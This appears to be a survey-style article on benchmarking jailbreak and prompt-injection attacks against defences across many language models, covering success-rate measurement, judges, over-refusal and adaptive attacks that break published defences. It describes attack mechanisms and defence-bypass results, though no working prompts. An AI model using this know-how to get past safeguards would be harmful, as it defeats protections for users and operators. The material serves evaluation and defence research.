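# Evaluating attacks and defences together across several language models

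## Models, attacks, defences and judges

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers first train it on a large amount of text, then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. This training does not reliably stop people who try to get around it, so companies that run these models add further safeguards, which attackers also try to bypass. To measure how well a safeguard works, researchers attack a model with and without it and count how many attacks succeed in each case.

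The number of successful attacks depends on more than the defence. An attack can succeed nearly always against one model and never against another, and a defence that stops it may also stop ordinary customers from getting their work done. Some studies therefore test combinations of several attacks, defences and models. Each combination has a target model (the language model under attack), an attack, usually a defence, a set of prompts, and a judge, which is the person, rule or model used to decide whether an output counts as a successful attack.

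### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give harmful content that it would normally refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security), describe it as a transformation. The attacker turns a harmful request that the model refuses into a different prompt, and the attack succeeds if the reply fulfils the original request. As a harmless analogy, suppose a restaurant's chatbot is instructed never to give out the recipe for the house sauce. It refuses when a customer asks directly, but gives the recipe when the customer asks in a roundabout way. This would be a jailbreak if the recipe were for something dangerous.

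In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, aiming to divert the model from the user's task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about holiday cottages, where the owner of one cottage has added a line telling AI systems to recommend his above the others. If the summary does so, the injection has worked, even though the summary would not count as harmful content.

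The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection by who attacks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's own user. In indirect prompt injection, it is a third party who controls a document, web page or other resource, and the user is often the victim. The terminology is not settled, since NIST also uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where users add instructions to override the operator's. An earlier edition of its report put jailbreaking under that heading, which the programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. For measurement, it helps to reserve "prompt injection" for third-party attacks because the two attacks need different tests of success. A jailbreak judge checks whether the output is harmful, while an injection judge checks whether the system followed the planted instructions.

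### Where a defence can act, and with what access

Attackers and defenders vary in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs, as any customer of a hosted model does. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal signals. Some access falls in between, such as when a provider also reveals the probability the model assigned to each word.

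Xu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act, which gives five places.

| Place | What happens there | Access the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A classifier or a rule screens the request before the model receives it, and blocks or alters it | Black-box |
| System prompt | The operator adds standing safety instructions to the text that the model receives | Black-box, if the operator can set this text |
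| Model training | The developer trains the model further so that it resists attacks by itself | White-box |
| Intervention during generation | Software watches the model's internal signals, or steers its choice of words, while it writes | White-box |
| Output filter | A classifier, a rule or a second model checks the finished answer and blocks or rewrites it | Mostly black-box |

The access column matters for any comparison across models. An operator can easily move a filter from one model to another, but a developer has to repeat a training defence on each model. Outsiders cannot test white-box defences on closed models. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a similar survey, ran nine defences, only five of which could be run on the hosted models in its sample.

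The places where defences act are less distinct than they appear in the table. The defence SmoothLLM sends several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt to the model and combines the replies, so it both alters the input and processes the output. Xu and colleagues list it as an output filter, while Hong and colleagues class it as input transformation. The same name can also refer to two different programs. The "perplexity filter" in Xu and colleagues' table screens incoming prompts and needs only black-box access, while the one that Hong and colleagues ran scores the model's answers by how improbable they are under the model and needs white-box access. Where a defence acts also affects what it can prevent, since an output filter comes too late if the model has already sent an email or deleted a file.

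Operators usually stack several defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven on Vicuna-7B, an older and weakly protected open model: two filters on the surface of the text, a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers, two probes that read the target model's internal signals, a cautionary system prompt, and a SmoothLLM-type scrambler. They attacked each defence separately with an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defence it faces. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut that to 3% and the scrambler cut it to 65%. The other five had no effect large enough for the experiment to detect.

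Layers also combine in ways that separate tests do not predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the layers' individual results that the full stack would reject 60% of harmless requests, but it rejected 83% when they ran it. The unit to test is therefore the defended system, meaning the target model together with any defences around or inside it.

### Why a success rate belongs to a configuration

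The usual result of such a test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful. Hong and colleagues argue that the ASR is the result of a configuration and "not an intrinsic property of a specific method". A configuration is one exact combination of model, attack, defence, prompt set and judge, with all their settings. On this view, an ASR of 90% describes the whole configuration, not the jailbreak or the model alone. The evidence for this view is strong.

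In one set of tests, GPTFUZZER, an attack that generates variants of stock prompts, succeeded 41.8% of the time against the undefended gpt-5.2 and 97% against the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues found a wider gap for another attack, LLM-Adaptive, which succeeded 99% of the time on DeepSeek-v3 and 0% on o1-mini. These models are no longer new and the percentages will have dated, but they show how much an attack's success can vary between models. Which model is more robust also depends on the attack. In Xu and colleagues' results, ReNeLLM succeeded 68.5% of the time on o1-mini and never on Qwen2.5-Max, while DrAttack succeeded 2.5% of the time on o1-mini and 49% on Qwen2.5-Max.

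An attack's name does not fully specify it, because many attacks use a second language model as a helper to write the prompts. Hong and colleagues ran one such attack, ABJAttack, against Qwen3-8B with four different helpers and changed nothing else. The attack success rate (ASR) was 27% when Qwen3-8B served as its own helper and 61% with Vicuna-13B, an older chat model without strong training to refuse. It was only 42% with the far more capable gpt-5.2, partly because gpt-5.2 refused to write some of the prompts.

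A defence's measured strength also varies with the attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, the guard model let through 3% of attempts. It let through 19% when they switched to a second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, even though that attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget. They conclude that a defence's strength depends jointly on the stack, the attacker and the target model.

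Results also depend on which prompts the researchers choose. Hong and colleagues built their set from 50 harmful requests that models often answered even without an attack and 50 that they rarely answered. Either half alone would presumably have given quite different rates.

Changing what the judge is shown can change the attack success rate (ASR) almost as much as changing the model. Hong and colleagues took the saved ABJAttack outputs and had one automated judge, the HarmBench classifier, score them twice. This judge receives a description of the harmful behaviour along with the output. The description was the original harmful request in the first pass and the full attack prompt in the second. For one helper model, the ASR was 10% in the first pass and 94% in the second, and across the four helpers the gap ranged from 71 to 87 percentage points. Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak using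 a judge that receives the original request and warn against using the rewritten prompt, but their ASR formula gives the judge the rewritten prompt. This may be a notation error, but a reader who implemented the formula as printed could get very different numbers.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) are directly comparable only if the model, attack, defence, judge and relevant settings match. The record for a hosted model should also include the test date, since a provider can change the model without changing its name.

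### Two requests through one defended system

A system might combine an input filter that removes words on a fixed list, a cautionary system prompt, a model with safety training, and an output filter that looks for forbidden phrases. Hong and colleagues tested similar filters, and their word list included "bomb" and "kill".

One user asks for instructions to make a poison, disguising the request so that it contains none of the words on the input filter's list. The filter passes it on, and the system adds its safety instructions and sends everything to the model. The model may recognise the request and refuse, fail to understand the disguise and write something irrelevant, or comply. If it complies, the output filter may still replace the answer with a fixed refusal. A second user asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. The input filter deletes "kill", and the model receives the incomplete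 sentence. It might guess the missing word and help, answer a different question, or refuse. If it helps, its answer may well contain the word "kill", and the output filter may then block it.

Either request can end in one of five ways.

| Outcome | After a harmful request | After a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by a filter | The attack failed | A false positive |
| Refused by the model | The attack failed | A needless refusal |
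| Answered harmfully | The attack succeeded | Harm that nobody asked for |
| Answered uselessly | The attack failed, perhaps by luck | The user gets nothing of value, though nothing refused |
| Answered well | A safe reply, such as a pointer to help; the attack failed | The result everybody wants |

The outcomes in the first two rows look almost the same to a user, and studies often merge them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) records a refusal if the model declines or if a guard flags the request. *DoubtProbe* (2026) scores only the final output of the whole system, for both harmful and harmless requests. Logging the two outcomes separately is still useful because it shows when the bare model, rather than the filter, is responsible for refusing a harmless question.

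Useless answers are the easiest to overlook because they make a system under attack look safer than it is and do not show up as refusals. Without any attack, Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 55.2% of Hong and colleagues' harmful requests. Under sixteen black-box attacks, the average fell to 24.8%. In the cases the researchers examined, the model could not understand the rewritten prompts, so the drop did not mean that the attacks had made it safer. Their input filter, which strikes words from prompts, cut hosted models' accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 69 percentage points but raised refusals by only 15, so most of the damage seems to have come from wrong or empty answers.

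Each remaining measure picks out some part of this table, or compares the table with and without the defence.

- Clean ASR is the share of harmful requests that the undefended model answers when somebody asks them plainly, with no attack.
- Defended ASR is the attack success rate on the defended system.
- Defence gain is the ASR without the defence minus the ASR with it, on the same prompts, in percentage points.
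- Detection rate is the share of attack prompts or harmful outputs that a detector flags.
- False positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks or flags.
- Benign utility is how well the system does ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it.
- Backfire is a case in which adding the defence turns a safe output into a harmful one.
- Overhead is the extra time, memory, training or tokens (the word fragments that models process) that a defence requires.

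### The system that refuses everything

If the whole system were replaced with a program that prints "I can't help with that" for every input, its defended ASR would be 0%, the best possible score, and no defence could show a larger gain over the same undefended model. The program would also refuse every harmless request, so it would have an FPR of 100% and no utility. A study that tests only attacks would still rank it first. Xu and colleagues make the same complaint about defences that always return safe-looking but uninformative text.

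A defence can block most attacks but also make models refuse many harmless questions. In Hong and colleagues' tests on hosted models, the output filter cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 26.5% to 2.7%, the lowest rate among the five defences tested there. It also cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions from 89.2% to 28.6% and raised refusals on them by 68 percentage points.

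A model can refuse harmful and harmless requests alike even without an added defence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then in a disguised format that swaps letters for look-alike characters. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In the disguised format, it refused 99% of both, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and only 30% of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would rank Llama above Qwen, even though Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

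Zhang and colleagues point out that a harmful-only score would be the same whether the model refused a request because of its content or only because of its format. One could argue that blanket refusal is the right policy for look-alike characters, since hardly any honest user writes in them, but they take no position on that. The effect also varies with the disguise. When requests were written in bold mathematical letters instead, Llama refused 59% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones.

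## How rare joint studies are, and why

A full joint study runs every attack against every defence on every model. A smaller design runs all the attacks on all the models without a defence, then tests the defences on only one model. With ten models, ten attacks and ten defences, the full design has 1,000 defended combinations and the smaller one has 100. The smaller design does not test whether a defence that works on the chosen model would also work on the other nine.

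Testing a defence on only one model can be misleading, because the result sometimes doesn't hold on another. Xu and colleagues tested SelfReminder, which adds a safety reminder to the system prompt, against an attack called Flip. It cut Flip's success rate by 90% on Llama-3-8B but had no effect on Mistral-7B, another small open model. Aligner, which has a second model rewrite the answers, showed the opposite pattern against ActorBreaker, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, cutting its success rate by 65% on Mistral and 2% on Llama.

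Researchers who publish joint studies usually say that few others exist. Two published comparison tables can be used to check this for jailbreaks, but neither covers prompt injection.

### Two tables of earlier work

Xu and colleagues compare 28 earlier benchmarks, software frameworks and surveys, and mark which of 13 measures each one covers. They write that 20 of the 28 judge attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone, but a count of their table gives 18. Defences get less coverage, with 14 works reporting how far a defence reduces attacks, five its effect on ordinary tasks, and five its overhead.

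Only three works are marked for all three defence measures: a survey by Peng and colleagues, a benchmark of guardrails by Zizzo and colleagues, and a study by Mai and colleagues of how jailbreak defences degrade performance. None is marked as covering both different sizes and different versions of the target model.

PandaGuard, a large benchmark by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), should probably be a fourth. Xu and colleagues mark it as not covering utility, but it measures how defences affect answers to ordinary instructions. With that correction, it would be the only one of the 28 to cover all three defence measures and both kinds of variation in models.

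Covering a measure is different from crossing the components, and the table by Hong and colleagues bears on crossing more directly. It lists 26 earlier works and records which components each one varied together. Twelve of the 26 reported fixed experiments of their own:

- Five crossed models, attacks and defences: JailbreakBench, PandaGuard, a 2024 study by Zihao Xu and colleagues, a study of guardrails by Wang and colleagues, and h4rm3l, a benchmark of attacks built from reusable parts.
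- Three crossed the components only in part: JailbreakRadar, SafeDialBench and the 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues.
- Four did not cross defences with anything: HarmBench, EasyJailbreak, JailbreakEval and a survey of prompt hacking.

The 2026 survey arguably belongs in the first group, since Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against five defences on two models. That would put six of the twelve studies in that group, so crossing is fairly common among studies that run experiments. But most of the crossed experiments are small. Apart from PandaGuard, which has 49 models, none of the six studies crossed defences with more than six models.

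Both tables need some caution because each comes from a paper presenting its own benchmark, which appears in the last row with a mark in every column. The counts also differ. Hong and colleagues list HarmBench with 32 models and one defence, while Shen and colleagues list it with 33 models and none. Hong and colleagues credit PandaGuard with 12 defences, which is the number in its software, but the benchmark ran nine. Corrections like these change a total by one or two and don't affect the general picture.

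### From HarmBench to TeleAI-Safety

HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in early 2024, provided a common set of harmful requests and a common way to run attacks. It covered many models and attacks but almost no defences. JailbreakBench, by Patrick Chao and colleagues, came out the same year with a shared repository of attack prompts and a public leaderboard. It tested combinations of only four models, four attacks and five defences. Zihao Xu and colleagues tested combinations of more attacks and defences, but on only three models.

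Among later projects, JailbreakRadar tested 17 attacks and eight defences, but it tested the attacks across models and the defences against attacks in separate experiments. PandaGuard expanded the range of attacks, defences and models together. In December 2025, *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) included 29 defences, the most so far.

| Study | Models | Attacks | Defences | How the defences were crossed |
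|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 32 or 33 | 18 | 0 or 1 | Not crossed |
| JailbreakBench | 4 | 4 | 5 | With models and attacks |
| Zihao Xu and colleagues | 3 | 9 | 7 | With models and attacks |
| JailbreakRadar | 9 | 17 | 8 | With attacks only |
| PandaGuard | 49 | 19 | 9 | With models and attacks |
| TeleAI-Safety | 14 | 19 | 29 | With attacks, on one model |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 | 13 | 5 | With attacks, on two models |

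PandaGuard is the largest study in the table that tests every combination of attack, defence and model. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a judge model gave the answer the top score of 10, so their success rates are low. Without a defence, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and more than 20% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Defences cut the rates by roughly a third to a half, and no defence was best on safety, cost and quality together. Shen and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval, which uses a model to compare answers to ordinary instructions. This detects worse answers but doesn't count the harmless requests that a defence blocks.

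In TeleAI-Safety, Chen and colleagues ran their attacks on 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but tested all 29 defences only on Vicuna-7B. Their tables cover 781 combinations, about a tenth of the number needed to test every attack and defence together on every model. As in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, how well a defence worked depended on the attack. A perplexity filter, which screens out improbable text, cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that produces odd-looking strings, from 58% to 3%. Against Morpheus, the team's own conversational attack, the same filter cut it only from 77% to 55%. The tables don't show whether the filter would help protect GPT-5. Chen and colleagues also promise in the introduction to quantify the trade-off between safety and utility, but the only metric they set out in the experiments section is the attack success rate (ASR).

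Joint studies of a few small models are not rare, but very few studies test combinations of attacks and defences on many models, including hosted ones, and also measure how much each defence harms legitimate users. PandaGuard is one, and Hong and colleagues ran another on eleven models. According to their table, theirs is also the only work that follows the same requests from plain to attacked to defended form, which is necessary for counting backfires.

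### The number of runs

The most obvious cause is multiplication. The number of answers a full crossing has to collect is

models × attacks × (defences + 1) × requests,

where the extra 1 is the undefended baseline. Shen and colleagues used 100 harmful requests, so a complete PandaGuard grid has 49 × 19 × 10 × 100 = 931,000 answers. They report about 3 billion tokens for the whole benchmark, which works out at some 3,200 tokens per answer once the attack, the defence and the judging are included. One more defence would add 93,100 answers.

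This total depends heavily on the choice of attacks. On Llama-3-8B, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 889 tokens for CodeAttacker, which fills in a template, and 444,005 tokens for LLM-Adaptive, which searches for a prompt that works. At the LLM-Adaptive average, attacking 49 undefended models with 100 requests each would take about 2.2 billion tokens. Repeating the search against each of nine defences would bring the total to around 22 billion. Researchers can avoid most of this computation by writing the prompts once and reusing them, but then they are no longer testing an adaptive attack.

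The work of running every combination explains why most crossings are small, but not why so few studies measure utility. Utility tests use harmless requests, which need no attacks. PandaGuard's grid has 9,310 combinations of model, attack and defence setting but only 490 of model and defence setting. They therefore add relatively little work to a study of this kind, and a team that could run the attacks could usually have run the utility tests too.

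### Methods that cannot run everywhere

Outsiders cannot test some combinations at all. Hong and colleagues, for example, could not apply four of their nine defences to hosted models. Xu and colleagues review 20 defences and class ten as specific to one model. Seven of those ten work by fine-tuning (further training).

Attacks have the same limits. Chen and colleagues report results for 19 attacks on open models and 15 on hosted ones. The hosted results omit GCG, AutoDAN, Random Search and LAA, which they describe as methods that use a model's internals or partial access to it. Random Search was among the most successful attacks on most of the open models, so a plain average over attacks would make the hosted models look more resistant than they are, relative to the open ones.

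One way round this is to prepare the prompts on an open model and send them to the hosted one, but that measures whether the prompts transfer rather than how well a direct attack works. When Xu and colleagues tried prompts on models other than those they were written for, the average success rate ranged from 4% for CipherChat to 43% for LLM-Adaptive. GPTFuzzer averaged 52% over ten models in direct attacks but only 8% in the transfer test. The two tests used different models, so the drop is not due to transfer alone, but a hosted model could easily look safe only because the prompts were written for another model.

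### Papers test what their own claim needs

A team that proposes an attack has to show that it beats earlier attacks, and a team that proposes a defence has to show that it stops some attacks. Neither has to test every attack against every defence on several models. The benchmarks that Shen and colleagues list beside their own have similar gaps. JailJudge, which studies judges, compares 18 of them but has only two attacks and three defences. EasyJailbreak, an attack toolkit, has 12 attacks and ten models but no defences. AISafetyLab has 13 attacks and 16 defences but only one model.

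This is a reasonable way to write a paper, and it probably explains the missing utility tests better than cost does. A defence paper gains nothing from a test that might show its method blocking ordinary users, unless reviewers ask for one. Anyone who later wants to combine the results can't compare the papers directly, because they share too few models, prompts and judges.

### Missing code and results that do not match

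Researchers can only test an attack against a defence if they can run both. Xu and colleagues found that 6 of 34 attacks and 4 of 20 defences have no open-source code. This is more a nuisance than a barrier, but it affects multi-turn attacks disproportionately, as two of the five lack open-source code.

Having the code does not settle the matter. Two of the studies above ran attacks of the same name on the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with these success rates:

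| Attack | Xu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 82% | 33% |
| GPTFuzzer | 87.5% | 38% |
| PAIR | 51% | 58% |

The gaps may come from differences in implementation, but the teams also used different harmful requests and different judges. Chen and colleagues' results for Vicuna match the average over 19 judges, one of which counted almost nothing as a success. If they averaged the Qwen results in the same way, that alone would lower the rates. A reader cannot use the published numbers to tell these effects apart, so a new team that gets 60% for ReNeLLM would not know whether its own code was at fault.

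Results can differ even within one paper. Xu and colleagues print two sets of results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HarmBench requests. Flip succeeded 26.5% of the time in the first set and 5% in the second, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 18.5% of the time in the first and 37% in the second. For o1-mini, the two sets are identical. Xu and colleagues do not explain the differences, which are as large as many of the effects that defence studies try to detect.

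### Targets and attacks that change

A hosted model can change or disappear during a long study, so a team that adds a defence a year later may be unable to rerun the baseline. Dated version names help by identifying which version was tested. Shen and colleagues tested two dated versions of GPT-4o as separate models, but they also list "Kimi-latest", which does not identify a fixed version. Results on an old version also do not reliably predict results on a new one. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack may stop working on a newer version of the same model, whereas Shen and colleagues found some Qwen3 models less safe than the older Qwen2.5.

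Hosted models may also come with safeguards that the researcher did not install. When Chen and colleagues investigated why hosted models resisted more attacks than open ones, they found that some prompts had triggered the providers' own content moderation. The "undefended" baseline for such a model therefore already includes a filter, which the provider can change at any time. A defence added on top will show a smaller gain than it would on the bare model.

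Meanwhile, new attacks keep appearing. Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues list, nine date from 2023, 17 from 2024 and eight from 2025. A benchmark with an attack list fixed at the end of 2023, shortly before HarmBench came out, could have included at most nine of them. Newer attacks can matter a good deal. Morpheus, the newest attack in *TeleAI-Safety*, was the most successful on seven of the nine hosted models. On o1, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 52% for the best older attack. Chen and colleagues built Morpheus themselves and had good reason to tune it well, so others should confirm the result. But adding a single attack like it to PandaGuard's grid would require another 49,000 answers, from models that may no longer be available.

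The harmful requests also become outdated, because developers can train on them once they are public. Xu and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning two older models on HarmBench. The average success rate of 13 attacks fell from 60% to 32% on HarmBench requests. It also fell by 26 points on new requests chosen to have little overlap with HarmBench, so the models had apparently learned more than the test items. Even so, HarmBench results are not comparable between a model trained this way and one that has never seen the benchmark, and outsiders usually cannot tell which kind a closed model is.

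## Choosing the models, attacks and defences to cross

A team that can't run every combination should decide what kind of attacker the defence should stop before it chooses the models, attacks, defences and harmful requests, because which combinations it can leave out depends on the attacker.

### The attacker

A description of the attacker covers access, knowledge and budget. Access can be black-box or white-box, and may include extra information, such as the score a filter gave each prompt. Knowledge is whether the attacker knows which defence is running and how it works. The budget is how many queries and attempts the attacker gets, and how much computing time.

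An attacker's knowledge of a defence can alone change the result of an evaluation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a prompt-injection defence for models that use tools. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes any of the same actions in both runs. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time when given full details of its design and code.

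The attacker's access matters in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors that screen for injected instructions, using each detector's confidence score to guide the search. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them. An ordinary customer would see at most a refusal, so these rates apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

The number of attempts an attack is allowed should match the situation being tested. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can try again after each refusal, while someone who plants instructions in a web page may get one chance and never see the reply.

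### The models

A sample of models should vary in family, size and access. Hong and colleagues used six hosted models from five companies and five open models from five families. With no defence, the same 16 attacks had an average success rate of 38.9% on OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and 4.7% on gpt-5.2, the other OpenAI model in the sample.

The weakness of this sample is that the open models are all small, while the hosted ones are presumably much larger. Hong and colleagues therefore don't attribute differences between the two groups to access alone, since size, safety training and the providers' own policies could also explain them. Adding a small and a large open model from one family would help separate the effect of size from that of access.

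### Attacks and defences by mechanism

Twenty attacks that all disguise a request as computer code would mostly test the same weakness. The 16 black-box attacks in Hong and colleagues' study are more varied. Five use a helper model to search for or refine a prompt, five rewrite the request in code, a cipher or another unusual format, five split the request up or conceal its purpose, and one fixes how the answer begins. Four further attacks use the model's internals.

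Even five attacks per mechanism were too few to rank the mechanisms. On hosted models, the format-changing attacks were 2.3 percentage points ahead, but leaving out one attack, CodeChameleon, put them 1.7 points behind. On open models, the attacks that search with a helper went from 3.9 points ahead to 2.0 points behind without GPTFUZZER. A varied selection is still worth having because it covers more weaknesses, but the results should be reported for each attack separately.

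The selection also limits which conclusions a study can support. Hong and colleagues tested only single-turn attacks and left out methods that need a specially trained helper model. None of their nine defences retrains the target model, so a developer can't use their results to judge whether safety training would work better than a filter.

Each mechanism also needs a fair representative. Hong and colleagues wrote the input and output filters themselves as simple baselines. In an appendix, they explain that both filters first look for a refusal phrase and, by default, block any text that has none. The output filter can therefore replace a good answer because it isn't a refusal, even if it contains no forbidden word. This probably explains much of the filters' loss of accuracy on harmless questions, so that loss is weak evidence of how better-designed filters would perform.

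### The harmful requests

The harmful requests should be the same for every configuration, distinct from one another, and possible to fulfil. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found duplicates and impossible requests in many existing sets, and wrote 55 of the 100 requests in *JailbreakBench* from scratch.

Hong and colleagues chose their 100 requests by difficulty. They sampled 100 requests from each of three public sets (HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench) and put all 300 to 29 models, with no attack and no defence. They then ranked the requests by average ASR across the models and seven judges, and kept the top 50 and the bottom 50. Models often answer the top 50, which leaves room for a defence to lower the ASR, and refuse the bottom 50 more often, which leaves room for an attack to raise it.

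Requests in the bottom half were "rarely answered" only relative to those in the top half. In this preliminary test, the average ASR was 89.3% for the top half and 46.4% for the bottom half, and even the most often refused request had an ASR of 21.7%. The rates were much lower in the main experiment, where the clean ASR on the same 100 requests averaged 10.3% on hosted models and 36.0% on open ones. The preliminary test used different models and judges, including a judge that counts almost any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, which probably explains most of the difference.

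Because the researchers dropped the middle 200 requests, their averages combine two extremes in equal parts and don't estimate how models would do on the three public sets or on real attackers' requests. If a defence lowers the ASR by 30 points on the easier half and 10 points on the harder half, the reported gain is 20 points, but with 20 easy requests and 80 hard ones it would be 14. The halves also differ in subject matter, as AIR-Bench supplied 34 of the harder 50 and two of the easier 50. Reporting each half separately requires no extra runs and would show readers how much the average depends on the mix.

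### Runs with no attack or no defence

Hong and colleagues count "no attack" and "no defence" as settings, so 16 attacks give 17 attack settings and five defences give six defence settings. The open models also accept the methods that need access to internals, which brings them to 21 attack settings and ten defence settings. The whole design is

(6 × 17 × 6) + (5 × 21 × 10) = 612 + 1,050 = 1,662 combinations,

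and 100 requests for each combination give 166,200 outputs. Of the 1,662 combinations, 1,380 have both an attack and a defence, 196 have only an attack, 75 have only a defence, and 11 have neither.

The 11 plain runs are needed to interpret the rest. Yi-1.5-6B and Qwen3-8B had similar average ASRs under attack, 46.4% and 44.0%, but their clean ASRs were 52% and 14%. The attacks made Qwen much less safe, while Yi already answered about half of the requests without them.

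The same requests appear in every run, so it is possible to split the change into two parts:

ASR under attack = clean ASR + newly harmful answers − harmful answers lost.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that got a harmful answer when asked plainly, plus the share where the attack produced a new harmful answer, minus the share where the attack lost one. For the hosted models, this is 10.3 + 20.4 − 4.2 = 26.5%. For the open models, it is 36.0 + 21.2 − 20.3 = 36.9%, which matches the reported 36.8% apart from rounding. The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups. The open models had a higher ASR because they complied with more plain requests, although they also lost more harmful answers under attack, often because they couldn't follow the rewritten prompt.

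Runs with a defence and no attack show whether the defence backfires on plain requests. Harmless tasks need a separate set of runs. Hong and colleagues used 300 harmless tasks for each of the 86 pairs of model and defence setting, producing 25,800 outputs, or 13% of the total across the two sets of tests.

### What to cut when money is short

Applied one at a time to this design, some possible cuts have the following effects.

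| Cut | Outputs left | What the study can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| None | 166,200 | |
| Leave out all methods that need a model's internals | 112,200 | How white-box attacks and defences perform |
| Leave out the six hosted models | 105,000 | Anything about the hosted models in the sample |
| Keep 8 of 16 black-box attacks and 2 of 4 white-box attacks | 87,400 | Each model's worst weakness, if the attack that finds it is among those cut |
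| Use 50 requests instead of 100 | 83,100 | Small differences between configurations |
| Test defences on one hosted and one open model only | 48,100 | Whether a defence's gain carries over to the other nine models |

Cutting models saves the most money but removes the main reason for a joint study. A team that wants to know whether a defence works across models should cut attacks or requests first.

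Cutting an attack can hide a model's weaknesses. GPTFUZZER exposed the only serious one in gpt-5.2, and without it the model's average attack success rate would have been about 2% instead of 4.7%. A small pilot that runs every attack on every undefended model can show which attacks to keep.

Dropping the no-attack runs would save only 8,600 outputs, about 5% of the total, and would make it impossible to tell whether an attack had any effect.

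### Attacking the defended system

The way to test a defence that takes the least compute is to save the prompts that worked on the undefended model and resend them with the defence on. Chao and colleagues did this for their table of defences. GCG's odd-looking strings succeeded 80% of the time on undefended Vicuna, but only 3% of the time with a perplexity filter.

This result shows that the filter stops those particular strings. GCG had optimised them against the bare model, without checking whether they would pass a filter. A search run against the defended system could have discarded the strings that the filter blocked and kept looking. Chao and colleagues point out that transferred prompts therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. In this case, an attacker could have used another method, since prompts from an attack that combines a hand-written template with random search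 succeeded 88% of the time against the same filter on the same model.

Hong and colleagues instead ran every attack against the model and defence together, so attacks that learn from replies were learning from the defended system's replies. This is the right procedure, but it doesn't make every attack adaptive. CodeChameleon, for example, rewrites each request by a fixed method and sends it once, whatever defence is in place.

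### Results of adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Against each, they used the attack they thought most likely to work, such as an automated search or an attacker model trained by trial and error. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported an attack success rate (ASR) near zero for the majority. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported ASR of 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% under an adaptive search. For two defences that change the prompt, the ASR rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

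The automated search was also compared with over 500 participants in an online competition. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. This doesn't show that a typical human attacker does better than the search, because hundreds of people have a much larger combined budget than one person.

These results are strong evidence that the original tests were too weak, but they don't show which defence is best. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its original benchmark, and warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They also didn't tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take.

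Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) make a comparison under the same conditions in *PISmith*. They trained a small model to write injected instructions, using only the defended system's outputs as feedback. They then tested it against Qwen3-4B, another small model, on 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Utility here is accuracy on these tasks. The fixed template combines several well-known injection tricks.

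| Defence | Utility | ASR, fixed template | ASR, trained attacker, one attempt | ASR, trained attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request after the outside text) | 74% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| Instructional (adds a warning to the prompt) | 73% | 83% | 92% | 99% |
| PromptArmor (a second model finds and removes injections) | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
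| DataFilter (removes suspicious content from the outside text) | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |

PromptArmor's defence gain is 27 percentage points against the fixed template and zero against one attempt by the trained attacker. DataFilter keeps 43 points of its 63-point gain but lowers utility by 11 points. Three detectors in the same experiment lower it by 2, 8 and 19 points. Yin and colleagues found that the defences with the least effect on ordinary tasks were generally the easiest to break, and that none combined high utility with a low ASR.

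Both teams had an interest in showing that their attacks worked. But they used different attackers and different tasks, and both broke Meta-SecAlign and the sandwich defence, so neither result is likely to depend on one team's set-up. The comparison of utility is less reliable because it comes from one small target model.

### Equal budgets and repeated attempts

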